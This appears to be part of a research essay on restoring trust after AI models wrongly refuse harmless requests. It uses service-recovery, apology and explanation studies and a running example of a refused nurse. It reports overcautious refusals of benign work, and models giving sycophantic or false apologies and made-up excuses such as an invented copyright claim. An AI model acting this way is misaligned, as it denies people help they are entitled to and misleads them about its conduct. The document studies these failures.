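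Full restoration is the right goal only if the user's trust was about right before the refusal. If the refusal was a rare mistake and the user overreacted, it makes sense for her to return to her earlier view. But a biologist who assumed that GPT-5.5 refused only dangerous protein-design work was wrong from the start, given that it refused many benign tasks in Weidener and colleagues' tests. An apology that restored the biologist's earlier trust would also restore that mistaken assumption. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) proposes replacing trust repair with "trust satisficing" (satisficing means settling for what is good enough).

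Some evidence suggests that assistants can limit the effects of excessive trust. When a user's trust was above 8 out of 10, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI add reasons why its own recommendation might be wrong. Users then accepted between 10% and 23% less of its bad advice, depending on the task. Making highly trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also helped. The caveats worked less well when every recommendation carried one. When the AI was overconfident, they left highly trusting users worse off than having no caveats.

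These methods change what a trusting user does without necessarily lowering her trust. They also require knowing how much she trusts the assistant. Participants reported their trust after every decision, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it reliably from their behaviour. The experiments did not include refusals, so we can only guess whether a line such as "I may be wrong to decline this" would help the nurse contest the wrongful ones or encourage her to contest them all.

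### What a good study would measure

In a good study, participants would rate their trust in the assistant's answers and in its refusals separately, before the refusal, after it and again after the repair. Without the first rating, researchers couldn't tell whether the repair restored trust or raised it above its original level. Participants could also estimate how many of the assistant's next twenty refusals will be mistaken. Comparing their estimates with the true number tests calibration directly, which d′ alone doesn't, because a user can be good at judging which refusals are more likely to be mistaken and still think far too many of them are justified.

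Participants would then meet new refusals, some wrongful and some justified, and choose whether to contest each one. The researchers would need to decide beforehand which refusals were wrongful, and to report how often participants contested each kind so that readers can work out the result for a different mix. They would need many more than twenty refusals of each kind across the sample. If someone contests none or all of one kind, z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. In the nurse's case, that correction changes the three values of d′ to 1.03, 1.58 and 0.67.

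The study should also include both correct and incorrect answers, to test whether an assistant's apology for a refusal makes people less careful about its other answers. It should record whether participants got the help they needed and how long it took, since the nurse could learn to judge refusals well and still get her figure too late.

The comparison groups matter as much as the measures. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and researchers typically test this by varying the trustworthiness and measuring reliance. For refusals, two groups could receive the same apology, but only one would get an assistant that had stopped refusing wrongly. If both groups came to accept refusals equally often, the apology would be restoring trust whether or not the assistant had improved. A third group with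 no apology would show how much trust recovers without one.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and identified two weaknesses that this study should avoid. Twenty of the studies used participants without relevant expertise, often on tasks in which they had no stake, and few tracked how reliance develops over time. Nurses with real clinical questions would be better participants than crowd workers pretending to be nurses, and the researchers should test them again weeks later, after they have had time to forget the apology and encounter a few more refusals.

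## The service recovery paradox and the evidence for it

After the nurse replied that her question was about a patient, the assistant could have apologised, given her the figure and added how soon treatment has to start. She might then have thought better of the assistant than if it had answered the first time. Marketing researchers call this the recovery paradox, in which a customer whose problem the provider handled very well ends up more satisfied than one who had no problem.

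Michael McCollough and Sundar Bharadwaj named the paradox in 1992. Two years earlier, Christopher Hart, James Heskett and Earl Sasser had written in the *Harvard Business Review* that "a good recovery can turn angry, frustrated customers into loyal ones". Evidence from hotels, banks and restaurants gives companies little reason to expect the paradox to hold for AI assistants. If it did, they could worry less about wrongful refusals and more about the recovery.

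### Why a failure might raise satisfaction

The usual explanation is that customers judge a recovery against how they expected the provider to respond to the failure. If the response is better than expected, a customer may end up more satisfied than she was before the failure. If it is worse, she has suffered a double deviation, a service failure followed by a failed recovery, and ends up even angrier. The same correction could therefore delight a user who thinks assistants never reverse a refusal but fail to impress a user who expected it.

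These expectations are easy to shift. In *The demand-what-you-want strategy to service recovery*, Kron, Björkman and colleagues asked 223 people how much compensation they would demand after an imagined service failure. People typically demanded between 1,000 and 1,400 Swedish kronor (around $120), but those who first read that customers usually receive 200 kronor asked for only about 800. A company could likewise make its recoveries seem generous by teaching users to expect very little, but users wouldn't get answers any sooner.

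De Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, describe two further explanations. One is that a failure interrupts a familiar routine, so the customer pays closer attention to what the provider does next and gives it more weight. The other is that a good recovery builds trust by showing the customer that the provider is able and willing to put things right, whereas a customer who has never had a problem doesn't know how the provider would handle one.

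That last explanation could make a rise in trust reasonable. Suppose the nurse used to think the assistant would wrongly refuse one question in 20 and give way half the time once she explained herself. She then expected to go without an answer once in every 40 questions. After the refusal and the quick correction, she thinks it wrongly refuses one question in 15 but gives way four times out of five. She now expects more refusals, but expects to go without an answer only once in every 75 questions. One correction is weak evidence for such a large change of mind, but it is relevant to whether she will get her next answer, while a charming apology or a month's free subscription is not.

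### What the 2007 meta-analysis found

De Matos and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They found 333 works on service failure and recovery, but only 21 had tested the paradox with data. They expressed each result as a correlation, r, which is positive if customers were more favorable toward the company after a failure and a strong recovery than with no failure, and negative if they were less favorable. The table gives the average correlations, corrected for sampling and measurement error.

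| Outcome | Samples | People | Average r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | .125 | .032 to .217 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −.072 | −.143 to −.002 |
| Word of mouth | 6 | 672 | −.080 | −.227 to .066 |
| Corporate image | 2 | 762 | −.084 | −.282 to .113 |

The paradox appeared only for satisfaction. The effect was r = .125, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a normal curve, the average customer after a strong recovery was more satisfied than about 60% of customers who had no failure.

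De Matos and colleagues report that the result for buying again is not significant (p = .068). But the confidence interval in their main results excludes zero, which would normally make the result significant, and elsewhere they give the interval's upper limit as .002. They seem to have calculated the p-values and intervals differently. The p-values for all four outcomes fit a t-distribution, which allows for the small number of samples, while the intervals fit a normal distribution, which doesn't. An interval based on the t-distribution would run from about −.15 to just above zero. On either calculation, the studies provide no evidence that a good recovery makes customers more inclined to buy again, and weak evidence of the opposite.

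De Matos and colleagues suggest that satisfied customers may not come back because they think about the recovery and what they got out of it when rating their satisfaction, but remember the company's original failure when deciding whether to return. They also cite a study of customers who had considered switching providers but stayed, in which the most important of 28 reasons for staying was that nothing had gone badly wrong. Similarly, the nurse may be grateful for the correction but still use the handbook next time.

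Even the satisfaction result is fragile. De Matos and colleagues excluded one study because its more than 48,000 customers would have dominated the average. The exclusion was defensible, but including the study would have changed the average from .125 to −.135. Results from individual samples ranged from −.450 to .595, so the average describes few of them well.

Much of the variation came from the type of business. The average was .495 in four hotel samples, .044 in five restaurant samples and −.057 in nine samples from other services. De Matos and colleagues point out that a hotel guest with a problem can't easily go elsewhere mid-trip, so she is more likely to ask the staff to fix it and to receive a recovery. Most users of AI assistants, by contrast, can paste a refused question into a rival product within seconds. On that reasoning, the figure for other services is a better guide to refusals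 than the one for hotels.

The average effect also varied with the design of the studies. It was .192 in samples that researchers followed over time and .042 in samples they measured once. It was .184 among students and .060 among everyone else. Both differences were of borderline significance. More troublingly, studies with more reliable questionnaires tended to find smaller effects (a correlation of −.62), although better measurement should make a real effect easier to see. The four samples with a better than even chance of detecting an average-sized effect had a higher average, .334, which favours the paradox.

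Only one of the studies measured trust. *The effects of service recovery on consumer satisfaction* (Kau and Wan-Yiun Loh, 2006) surveyed mobile phone customers in Asia and found that those who were more satisfied with the recovery also trusted the company more. But customers who were happy with how the company had handled their complaint still trusted it less than customers who had been satisfied from the start. This is a single study of phone companies, and people may judge an AI assistant differently. Still, its results agree with the experiments on robots and AI systems in the following sections, in which trust returned to about its old level or stayed below it.

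### Earlier selves and other customers

Researchers have tested the paradox with two comparisons. Some ask the same customers for ratings before the failure and after the recovery. Others compare customers who had a failure and a recovery with customers who had neither. De Matos and colleagues combined both kinds in their averages, but the two can produce opposite results.

If the nurse rated the assistant 5 out of 7 before the refusal and 6 after the correction, her satisfaction has risen. But colleagues who also started at 5 and met no refusals may have risen to 6.5 over the same weeks as they got used to the assistant, in which case the refusal left her rating half a point lower than theirs. A company deciding whether to prevent refusals or get better at apologising for them needs the comparison with her colleagues, because it shows what would have happened without the failure.

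Comparing groups can also mislead when researchers don't assign people to them at random. Customers who say a company handled their complaint superbly may be unusually patient or easy to please, and they might have rated the company highly without any failure.

Results also depend on what researchers ask people to rate. *The impact of the recovery paradox on retailer-customer relationships* (2009) describes two experiments in which students imagined that a video shop had sold or rented them a faulty product. After a strong recovery, their satisfaction with the relationship was higher than it would have been without the failure, but their satisfaction with the shop itself only returned to its original level. Similarly, an apology might make a user feel warmer towards an assistant without making her think it is any better at its job.

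### Later tests

Since 2007, larger studies of real customers have found the paradox to be rare or absent. Michel and Meuter (2008), in *The service recovery paradox*, used more than 11,000 interviews with bank customers about real encounters. The paradox did occur, but seldom, and the differences were statistically significant but small. Privacy rules prevented Michel and Meuter from checking what the customers did afterwards.

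Online banking is closer to an AI assistant, because customers deal mainly with software. In *The effects of service failures and recovery on customer loyalty in e-services*, Sousa and Voss surveyed users of one such service and found the paradox only in a small group who thought the recovery outstanding. In that group, the effect on intended loyalty was substantial. But customers' own ratings determined who was in the group, so it may have included many people who rate everything highly.

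Studies of restaurants have mostly failed to find the paradox. *Revisiting the service recovery paradox in the restaurant industry* (Kim, Du and Youn, 2021) tested for it among real diners and in an experiment with written scenarios, and found it in neither. *The Long-Term Impact of Service Failure and Recovery* (Norvell, Kumar and Dass) tracked customers of casual restaurants over time. Customers who had no problem were more satisfied than those whose problem the restaurant had resolved. The customers' later visits followed a substantially different pattern from their early ratings, which is another reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of reliance.

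A company can produce the paradox by paying enough compensation. Edström, Nylander and colleagues, in *Where service recovery meets its paradox*, asked 40 people to imagine arriving at a hotel that had given away their double room and could offer only a single with an extra bed. On average, participants wanted 1,204 kronor in compensation, about 80% of the 1,500 kronor they had paid, before they would be more satisfied than with a faultless stay. A second experiment with different people supported that threshold. Receiving 633 kronor left them less satisfied than a faultless stay, and 1,774 kronor left them more satisfied. A free assistant has no payment to refund, and the most valuable thing it can offer is usually the answer it should have given in the first place.

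Researchers still disagreed in 2022, when Edström and colleagues listed six studies that had found the paradox and six that had not. Such a tally gives little information about the size of the effect, but it gives no indication that later work had settled the question in the paradox's favour.

### Whether a wrongful refusal meets the conditions

The paradox may be real but occur only under certain conditions. In *The service recovery paradox*, Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007) proposed four conditions based on role-playing experiments with business students. The paradox is most likely when the customer considers the failure mild, has not experienced a previous failure with the company, thinks the cause is unlikely to recur, and believes the company had little control over the cause.

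*An Empirical Examination of the Moderators of the Service Recovery Paradox* (Magnini, 2004) reports figures from a similar experiment in which 291 students imagined problems at a hotel, such as a room without working internet, followed by an excellent recovery. The instructions set their prior satisfaction at 6 out of 9, and any later rating above 6 counted as a paradox. The percentages below are the shares of ratings above 6. Those for control combine four pairs of scenarios, all of which showed a difference in the same direction.

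| Comparison | More favourable version | Less favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mild: 45.6% | Severe: 14.2% |
| History | First failure: 79.7% | Second failure: 35.1% |
| Hotel's control over the cause | Little: 58.7% | Much: 30.9% |
| Kind of failure | Process: 86.8% | Outcome: 32.3% |

The percentages are probably too high. No group of students rated a stay without a failure, so a student who would give any decent hotel a 7 counted as an example of the paradox. The differences between scenarios are more informative than the percentages.

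Many wrongful refusals do only mild harm. Someone who wants to blow up a balloon can manage without instructions. But the harm depends on what the user needed the answer for. If a refusal delays a nurse in treating a patient, a polite correction is unlikely to leave the nurse more satisfied than before the refusal, and a light-hearted one could make things worse. *Spinning the Wheel* (Nazifi, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) found that letting customers spin a prize wheel for their compensation could raise satisfaction after mild failures and lower it after severe ones. The study didn't test the paradox, but its result agrees with the condition that the harm must be mild.

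Whether a refusal is the user's first depends largely on her work. People who ask an assistant for recipes and travel advice may go months without one, while a biologist who designs proteins could get several in a morning, judging by Weidener and colleagues' tests. The paradox is therefore least likely for the specialists whom wrongful refusals affect most. It may become less likely after the first refusal even if the assistant handles each one well. In Magnini's scenario of a second failure, the staff had quickly cleaned a dirty bathroom when the guest complained about it the first time, but the share of students showing the paradox still fell by more than half.

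The condition about recurrence is harder for an assistant to meet. Magnini found the paradox more often when students thought the problem was unlikely to happen again, but he seems to have swapped the descriptions of the two versions of that scenario, so the percentages are difficult to use. The training and filters that cause most wrongful refusals stay the same until the company changes them, and Jordan's repeated prompts suggest that chance explains only a minority of refusals.

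The nurse might still see the cause as temporary if she blames the refusal on her bare one-line question and expects that mentioning the ward will prevent another. She would be right if the model had misread her question, but possibly wrong if the subject had triggered a filter. Assuring her that it won't happen again would encourage the same belief, but if nobody had fixed anything, the assistant would be meeting the condition by misleading her.

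Companies also have a lot of control over refusals, since they train the models and choose how sensitive the filters are. They have the best excuse when a request is ambiguous, as the nurse's was, although even then the assistant could have asked a question first. They have no such excuse for refusing the balloon question.

These conditions can conflict. Refusals of plainly harmless requests tend to do little damage, but they are the easiest for the company to prevent. The company has a better excuse for refusing ambiguous requests, but these often concern overdoses, weapons or security flaws, where a professional with a legitimate purpose may have a lot to lose from a refusal. The nurse's case meets the control condition fairly well but the mild-harm condition poorly, and the balloon case does the reverse.

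Magnini's last comparison suggests that speed could matter. The students imagined either getting a bad haircut at the hotel's salon (an outcome failure) or waiting 45 minutes for a good one despite having an appointment (a process failure). The wait produced the paradox far more often. A refusal that the assistant reverses within a minute is more like the wait, because the user gets what she came for slightly late. If the assistant apologises but still withholds the answer, the failure is more like the bad haircut.

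## Apologies after a mistaken refusal

An apology is the easiest response to a wrongful refusal, because it takes one sentence and the assistant can offer it with or without giving the nurse her figure. The refusal may have begun with "I'm sorry", as chatbots' refusals often do. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, define an apology as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret. By that definition, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is not an apology, because it acknowledges no responsibility.

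### The parts of an apology

In a full apology, the speaker names the error, accepts responsibility, expresses regret, commits to change and offers some repair. The table shows how each part might look in the nurse's case and one way it could fail.

| Part | What the assistant might write | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the error | "I refused a clinical question that I should have helped with." | "Sorry for any confusion" names no error. |
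| Responsibility | "I should have asked why you needed the figure." | The reply blames her wording. |
| Regret | "I'm sorry this held you up with a patient waiting." | The reply dwells on the assistant's supposed feelings. |
| Commitment | "For the rest of this conversation, I'll ask before assuming a question is about you." | The assistant makes a promise about a filter it doesn't control. |
| Repair | The figure, and how soon treatment has to start | The apology comes without the figure. |

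*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of an apology, which include identifying the moral principle that makes the harm wrong and recognising the injured person as a moral agent. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can lack several of the features and still count as an apology. A recorded apology for a long wait on the phone has only a few of them.

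One of their examples comes close to a refusal. In November 2024, a user asked a chatbot running Llama 3.1 70B for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't provide them and apologised "for any inconvenience". When the user asked why, it replied that links might infringe copyright and repeated the apology. The user objected that this made no sense, and only then did the chatbot admit that it didn't know the reasons for the policy and shouldn't have made the copyright claim. In this third apology, it named an error and accepted responsibility for it, but the user still had no links.

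### Apologies as signals

A user has good reason to trust an assistant more after an apology only if the apology is evidence of how it will behave. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that the assistant will improve, meaning that it will handle her next overdose question properly. What she should think after an apology depends on how often assistants that will improve apologise (a) and how often the others do (b). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

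probability of improvement after an apology = (prior × a) ÷ (prior × a + (1 − prior) × b)

- If both kinds apologise 80% of the time: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5
- If the rates are 80% and 20%: (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

In the first case, she has learned nothing, and the same would be true if both kinds always apologised. In the second, she would also learn something from not getting an apology, and should lower her estimate to 0.2.

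Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) apply this reasoning to companies in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*. If apologising is free, untrustworthy companies will do it as often as trustworthy ones, so customers should ignore it. An apology that costs something can work as a signal because a trustworthy company gains more from keeping the customer, while an untrustworthy company's customers will eventually find it out and leave anyway. The model also predicts that apologies matter most when the customer is unsure. For example, with rates of 80% and 20%, a nurse who already put the probability of improvement at 0.95 would raise it only to 0.99.

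Generating an apology takes a language model almost no computation, and a developer can train any model to apologise after every complaint. In another example from Magnus and colleagues, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft Copilot that one of its earlier answers had been wrong and had cost $130. Copilot said that it was "really sorry" and that the user's trust was important to it, before the user had identified the answer.

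*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) provides data on a related question, whether an apology shows that a model has changed its answer. The researchers challenged 14 models' answers to questions with prepared objections and used another model to classify the 32,340 replies. The models apologised in 33% of replies and kept the original claim in 59% of those. They kept it in 68% of replies without an apology. Overall, the models changed, softened or dropped their claim in 35% of replies, so seeing an apology should raise a user's estimate that this has happened only from 35% to 41%. With the same rates, an initial estimate of 50% would rise to about 57%.

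The tone of the objection mattered more. Models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, although the strength of a challenge was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong. About 96% of the original answers to the factual questions were right, so keeping the claim was usually correct and apologising was misleading. These rates are for challenges to answers, and nobody has shown that they hold for refusals. If they did, a nurse who complained angrily would be more likely to get an apology than one who complained politely, but hardly more likely to get the figure she asked for.

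An apology that required no sacrifice could still be informative if the developer made it depend on evidence of a mistake. If an assistant apologised only after the conversation had shown that its refusal was wrong, the user would at least learn that it had recognised the error. She still wouldn't know whether it would make the same mistake again.

### Uber's apologies for late rides

Halperin and colleagues tested their model on 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets in 2017. All had arrived much later than the app first estimated, generally by at least 10 to 15 minutes. A separate analysis had found that riders with very late trips later spent 5–10% less than similar riders who arrived on time.

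An hour after the late trip, Uber sent an email to riders in seven of the eight groups. Three groups received only an apology, three received an apology with a $5 coupon, and one received only the coupon. The basic apology acknowledged the delay, the "status" apology added that the bad estimate was Uber's fault, and the "commitment" apology said Uber was working hard to give reliable arrival times. The table shows the estimated change in riders' later spending, after subtracting the value of any coupons, compared with riders who received no email.

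| Email | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Status apology | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Commitment apology | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon alone | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Status apology and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Commitment apology and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so chance could explain many of these differences. The coupon seems to have raised spending slightly, and adding an apology to it made little difference. Without a coupon, the effect of apologising got worse over time. The effect was significantly negative by day 84 when Halperin and colleagues combined the three messages.

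The experiment was a weak test of wording, because riders opened only about 30% of the emails. If the unopened emails had no effect, the effects on riders who read the others could be about three times as large as the table suggests, which is still only a few per cent. The apologies also never included the word "sorry" in their subject lines or main text. Users should at least notice an assistant's apology, because it appears in a reply they are already reading.

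Coupons that Uber sent at random times worked significantly worse than coupons sent after a late trip. The two offers had different terms, but the result suggests that riders saw the coupon partly as amends for the delay. For a wrongly refused user, the nearest equivalent to the coupon is the missing answer, but the comparison is loose because the late riders still reached their destinations.

Apologies without compensation may improve ratings more than they change behaviour. Halperin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on an auction website, in which an apology persuaded more customers to improve their rating of a seller than an offer of money did. Changing a rating requires almost nothing of the customer, and the offer of money may have looked like a bribe.

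Some riders had a second or third late trip, and Halperin and colleagues varied whether these riders got another apology. A second apology with a coupon made no clear difference. Riders who got a third one spent less than riders who also had three late trips but got only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that riders treated each apology as a promise, which the next late trip broke. This part of the experiment used the commitment message, which fits that explanation. But repeated apologies without a coupon had no significant effect, although they made the same promise. Perhaps this is because more people opened the emails that advertised $5.

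The biologist whose work triggers several refusals in a morning is in a similar position to these riders. The first apology may do little harm, but by the third she has good evidence that apologies don't predict improvement.

### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The effect of an apology also depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is admitting. Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant's last employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version of the allegation, she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence). In the other, she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and took responsibility or denied the allegation and blamed office politics.

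The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales. The first two columns of figures come from a separate group of 71 students, who gave ratings before and after hearing the allegation but didn't see her response.

| Rating and kind of failure | Before allegation | After allegation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her integrity, competence failure | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
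| Her integrity, integrity failure | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Willingness to hire, competence failure | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to hire, integrity failure | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

Apologising worked better than denial for the failure of competence, but worse for the failure of integrity. Neither response fully restored the students' willingness to hire her. Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Capable people sometimes perform badly, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology that promises better work is believable. But people assume that only dishonest people cheat, so someone who admits to cheating once is judged dishonest, and later honesty does little to change that judgment.

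In a second experiment with 444 students, an official investigation found the applicant guilty or innocent after she had either apologised or denied the accusation. When she was found guilty, the students were more willing to hire her if she had apologised than if she had denied it, whether the accusation concerned competence (4.21 against 2.85) or integrity (4.07 against 2.82). When she was found innocent, an apology made little difference if the accusation concerned competence (5.20 against 5.31) but clearly hurt her chances if it concerned integrity (4.38 against 5.67).

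An assistant can't usefully deny a refusal, since the user has just read it. The experiments are more relevant for their distinction between failures of competence and failures of integrity. The balloon refusal is plainly a failure of competence, so an apology should work fairly well. The nurse may also see a failure of competence if she thinks the assistant misread her. But if she blames the company's priorities, she sees a failure of integrity, and an apology only confirms that the company holds a principle she finds unacceptable.

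Research on robots has tended to treat refusals as a matter of integrity. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to come at once when the player called. Webb and colleagues expected this to make players doubt the robot's commitment to the team rather than its skill. Trust among the 38 players fell from about 8 out of 10 to about 4.5. The refusal was justified, because the robot was helping someone out of the building, and there was no company behind it for players to blame. The drop shows that a refusal can badly damage trust even when the machine has made no error, but the trust rating alone can't show which kind of trust the players lost.

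These findings give an assistant an incentive to apologise falsely. If a company's filter blocked the nurse's question but the assistant apologises for misreading it, she will probably see a failure of competence and forgive it more easily.

### Wording, and who makes the correction

Experiments with chatbots have tested apologies and corrections after wrong answers, but not after refusals. Their findings about how to word these responses may apply to wrongful refusals better than their findings about trust, because a wrongful refusal mainly damages trust in the assistant's other refusals.

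In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake. In one it got the time of a restaurant booking wrong, in another it invented a citation, and in the third it suggested nursing and teaching as careers to a woman who liked problem-solving. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, each followed by the same correction. The rote version was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory version added the cause of the mistake, and the empathic version described how the mistake might affect the user.

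Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. When the chatbot had invented a citation, none of the differences was statistically significant. When it had given biased career advice, people preferred the empathic apology, and the explanatory one was not clearly better than "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology attributed the bias to the chatbot's training data, which some participants saw as shifting the blame.

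Of the three scenarios, the career advice is probably the closest to the nurse's case, because the chatbot made an unwelcome assumption about the user. If so, explaining why the assistant suspected self-harm could sound to her like an excuse unless the assistant also admitted that the assumption was wrong. This is a guess from a single scenario, and the career advice was also open to a charge of sexism, unlike the refusal she received.

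Participants' reasons for their choices suggest what to avoid in an apology. Of those who chose a rote apology, 61% liked its brevity. When people rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% of excuses or blame-shifting. A few people who rejected empathic apologies found them patronising or grovelling. A nurse with a patient waiting would presumably tolerate a long apology even less.

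Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, not whether any of them restored trust. Every conversation in the study ended with a successful correction and a satisfied user, and the researchers did not include a version without an apology. Their results therefore can't show that any apology is better than correcting the mistake alone.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) compared three sources of correction for a chatbot's false claim. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

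| Who corrected Drew | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Several participants took the correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. This goes further than their data, because they didn't ask about trust before the error and had no group in which the error went uncorrected or never happened. Drew's trust rating of 5.59 after correcting itself could be a full recovery, a partial one, or no recovery if the other two corrections lowered trust. The reported statistics imply that the main analysis covered only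 102 of the 120 people.

Still, the result is relevant to assistants that hand blocked requests to another model. If Claude Fable 5's filter stopped the nurse's question and Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, she would have her figure, but she might credit the older model and still doubt the newer one, perhaps rightly. The experiment also differs from most refusals because Drew raised the mistake without prompting. An assistant that has refused the nurse usually has no new evidence of its mistake until she explains herself, and by then she has done much of the correcting herself.

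### Refusals that were reasonable on the text

The assistant had a reason to be careful with the nurse's one-line question, so whether it owes her an apology depends on what it would be apologising for. "I was wrong to be cautious" would be untrue. But it can honestly apologise for not asking why she needed the figure, and for the delay, without treating its caution as a mistake:

"I'm sorry for the delay. Your question didn't say who it was about, and I should have asked."

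The assistant accepts less blame in this apology than in the one in the table of parts, and this one is more accurate. It is also useful if the model, rather than a filter, made the decision, because she learns that mentioning the ward might help next time.

An apology for the caution itself could do some harm. In Kim and colleagues' study, an innocent applicant lost support when she apologised for something she hadn't done, particularly when the accusation reflected on her character. By analogy, an assistant that confesses to insulting the nurse may persuade her that it did insult her. The assistant also can't verify that she is a nurse, and if it apologises profusely to everyone who claims a medical job, it teaches users that its caution was never serious.

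When a refusal is justified, the assistant has no error to name or responsibility to accept. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that current chatbots tend to take responsibility for anything that displeases the user, without pushing back. A person who is refused help poisoning a relative will also be displeased, and may complain more forcefully than the nurse. The assistant can be courteous to that person, but if it apologises, its apologies to people like the nurse also become less informative, for the reason given in the calculation above.

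### Whether a machine can apologise

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't apologise, however well they choose their words. They see apologising as an act, like making a promise or giving a verdict, and say it requires a speaker who can take responsibility and who has beliefs about themselves. A person who apologises believes "I did this", but the paper argues that a chatbot writes "I" only because people did so in its training text, and that it expresses sorrow without feeling it.

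Magnus and colleagues also consider whether users could pretend that a chatbot has apologised, even if it can't really do so. Some philosophers think that chatbots can't really assert anything either, but that users can sensibly pretend they do. If a chatbot names the capital of France, the pretence is useful because it directs the user to a fact about the world. Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised is not useful in this way, because it only supports further pretences about the chatbot, such as that it feels sorry and intends to do better.

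The argument is strongest against the regret and the commitment, but an apology also contains ordinary statements about the world, such as "I refused because your question looked like a sign of self-harm" and "treatment works best if it starts early." The nurse can use the second and perhaps test the first. If Magnus and colleagues are right, the assistant could leave out the sorrow without losing much of value to her. Ashktorab and colleagues, who include all three of these philosophers, set the question aside in their experiment by counting as an apology any words that would be one if a person said them sincerely.

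Magnus and colleagues accept that many users don't experience these apologies as empty, so the philosophical question matters in practice. If the nurse trusts the assistant more because she believes it feels bad about her patient, her new trust rests on a belief that is probably false and doesn't help her judge its next refusal. If the assistant displayed distress to keep her from leaving, it would be manipulating her.

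The company can apologise, because it has people who can accept responsibility and it can change what caused the refusal. In Ashktorab and colleagues' survey, about 31% of participants' explanations of who is responsible for a chatbot's actions referred to the people behind it. Suppose the company told the nurse that its filter had wrongly blocked her question and that it had since changed the filter. Such an apology would take more work than writing a sentence, and she could check it by asking the question again.

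## Explanations for a mistaken refusal

The company's apology would help the nurse mainly because it contains an explanation she could test. Respondents in Ashktorab and colleagues' survey preferred apologies that included an explanation, which suggests that many people like explanations, but they may also like false or useless ones.

### What an explanation can cover

After a wrongful refusal, an assistant can explain the rule it applied, what it inferred about the user, how it went wrong, or what would change its decision.

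| What the assistant explains | What it might write | What the nurse still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | "I don't give toxic doses to people who may be at risk." | Why it applied the rule to her |
| Its inference | "I read your question as a possible sign of self-harm." | What in the question suggested that |
| The error | "You hadn't said who it was about, and I assumed the worst." | How often it makes this mistake |
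| What would change the decision | "If you tell me when the patient took the tablets, I can help." | Whether it really will |

Citing the rule may be enough to explain a justified refusal. After a wrongful refusal, the nurse probably agrees with the rule and objects only to the assistant applying it to her. If the assistant repeats the rule, it defends the refusal and again implies that she is at risk.

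Explaining the inference addresses the mistake more directly, but it can hurt the user. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes express concern in a way that treats the user as mentally ill. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional for anyone with thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such concern can be as judgmental as open disapproval. The assistant could instead tell the nurse that people at risk sometimes ask the same question. This describes her text, which was all the assistant had, without diagnosing her.

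If an assistant wrongly refuses to give a clinician a dosage figure, telling her what would change the decision is the quickest way to get her the figure. It also gives everyone else the same instructions, including someone planning an overdose. The assistant reveals less about how to get around the refusal if it asks for facts that affect the answer, such as when the patient took the tablets, than if it asks only for a job title.

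Models that refuse a request seldom explain much beyond why it is bad. Of the refusals Li and colleagues collected, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules or policies, and 1% cited an inability to comply. All the prompts were harmful, so the mix may differ for wrongful refusals.

### Rare and frequent refusals

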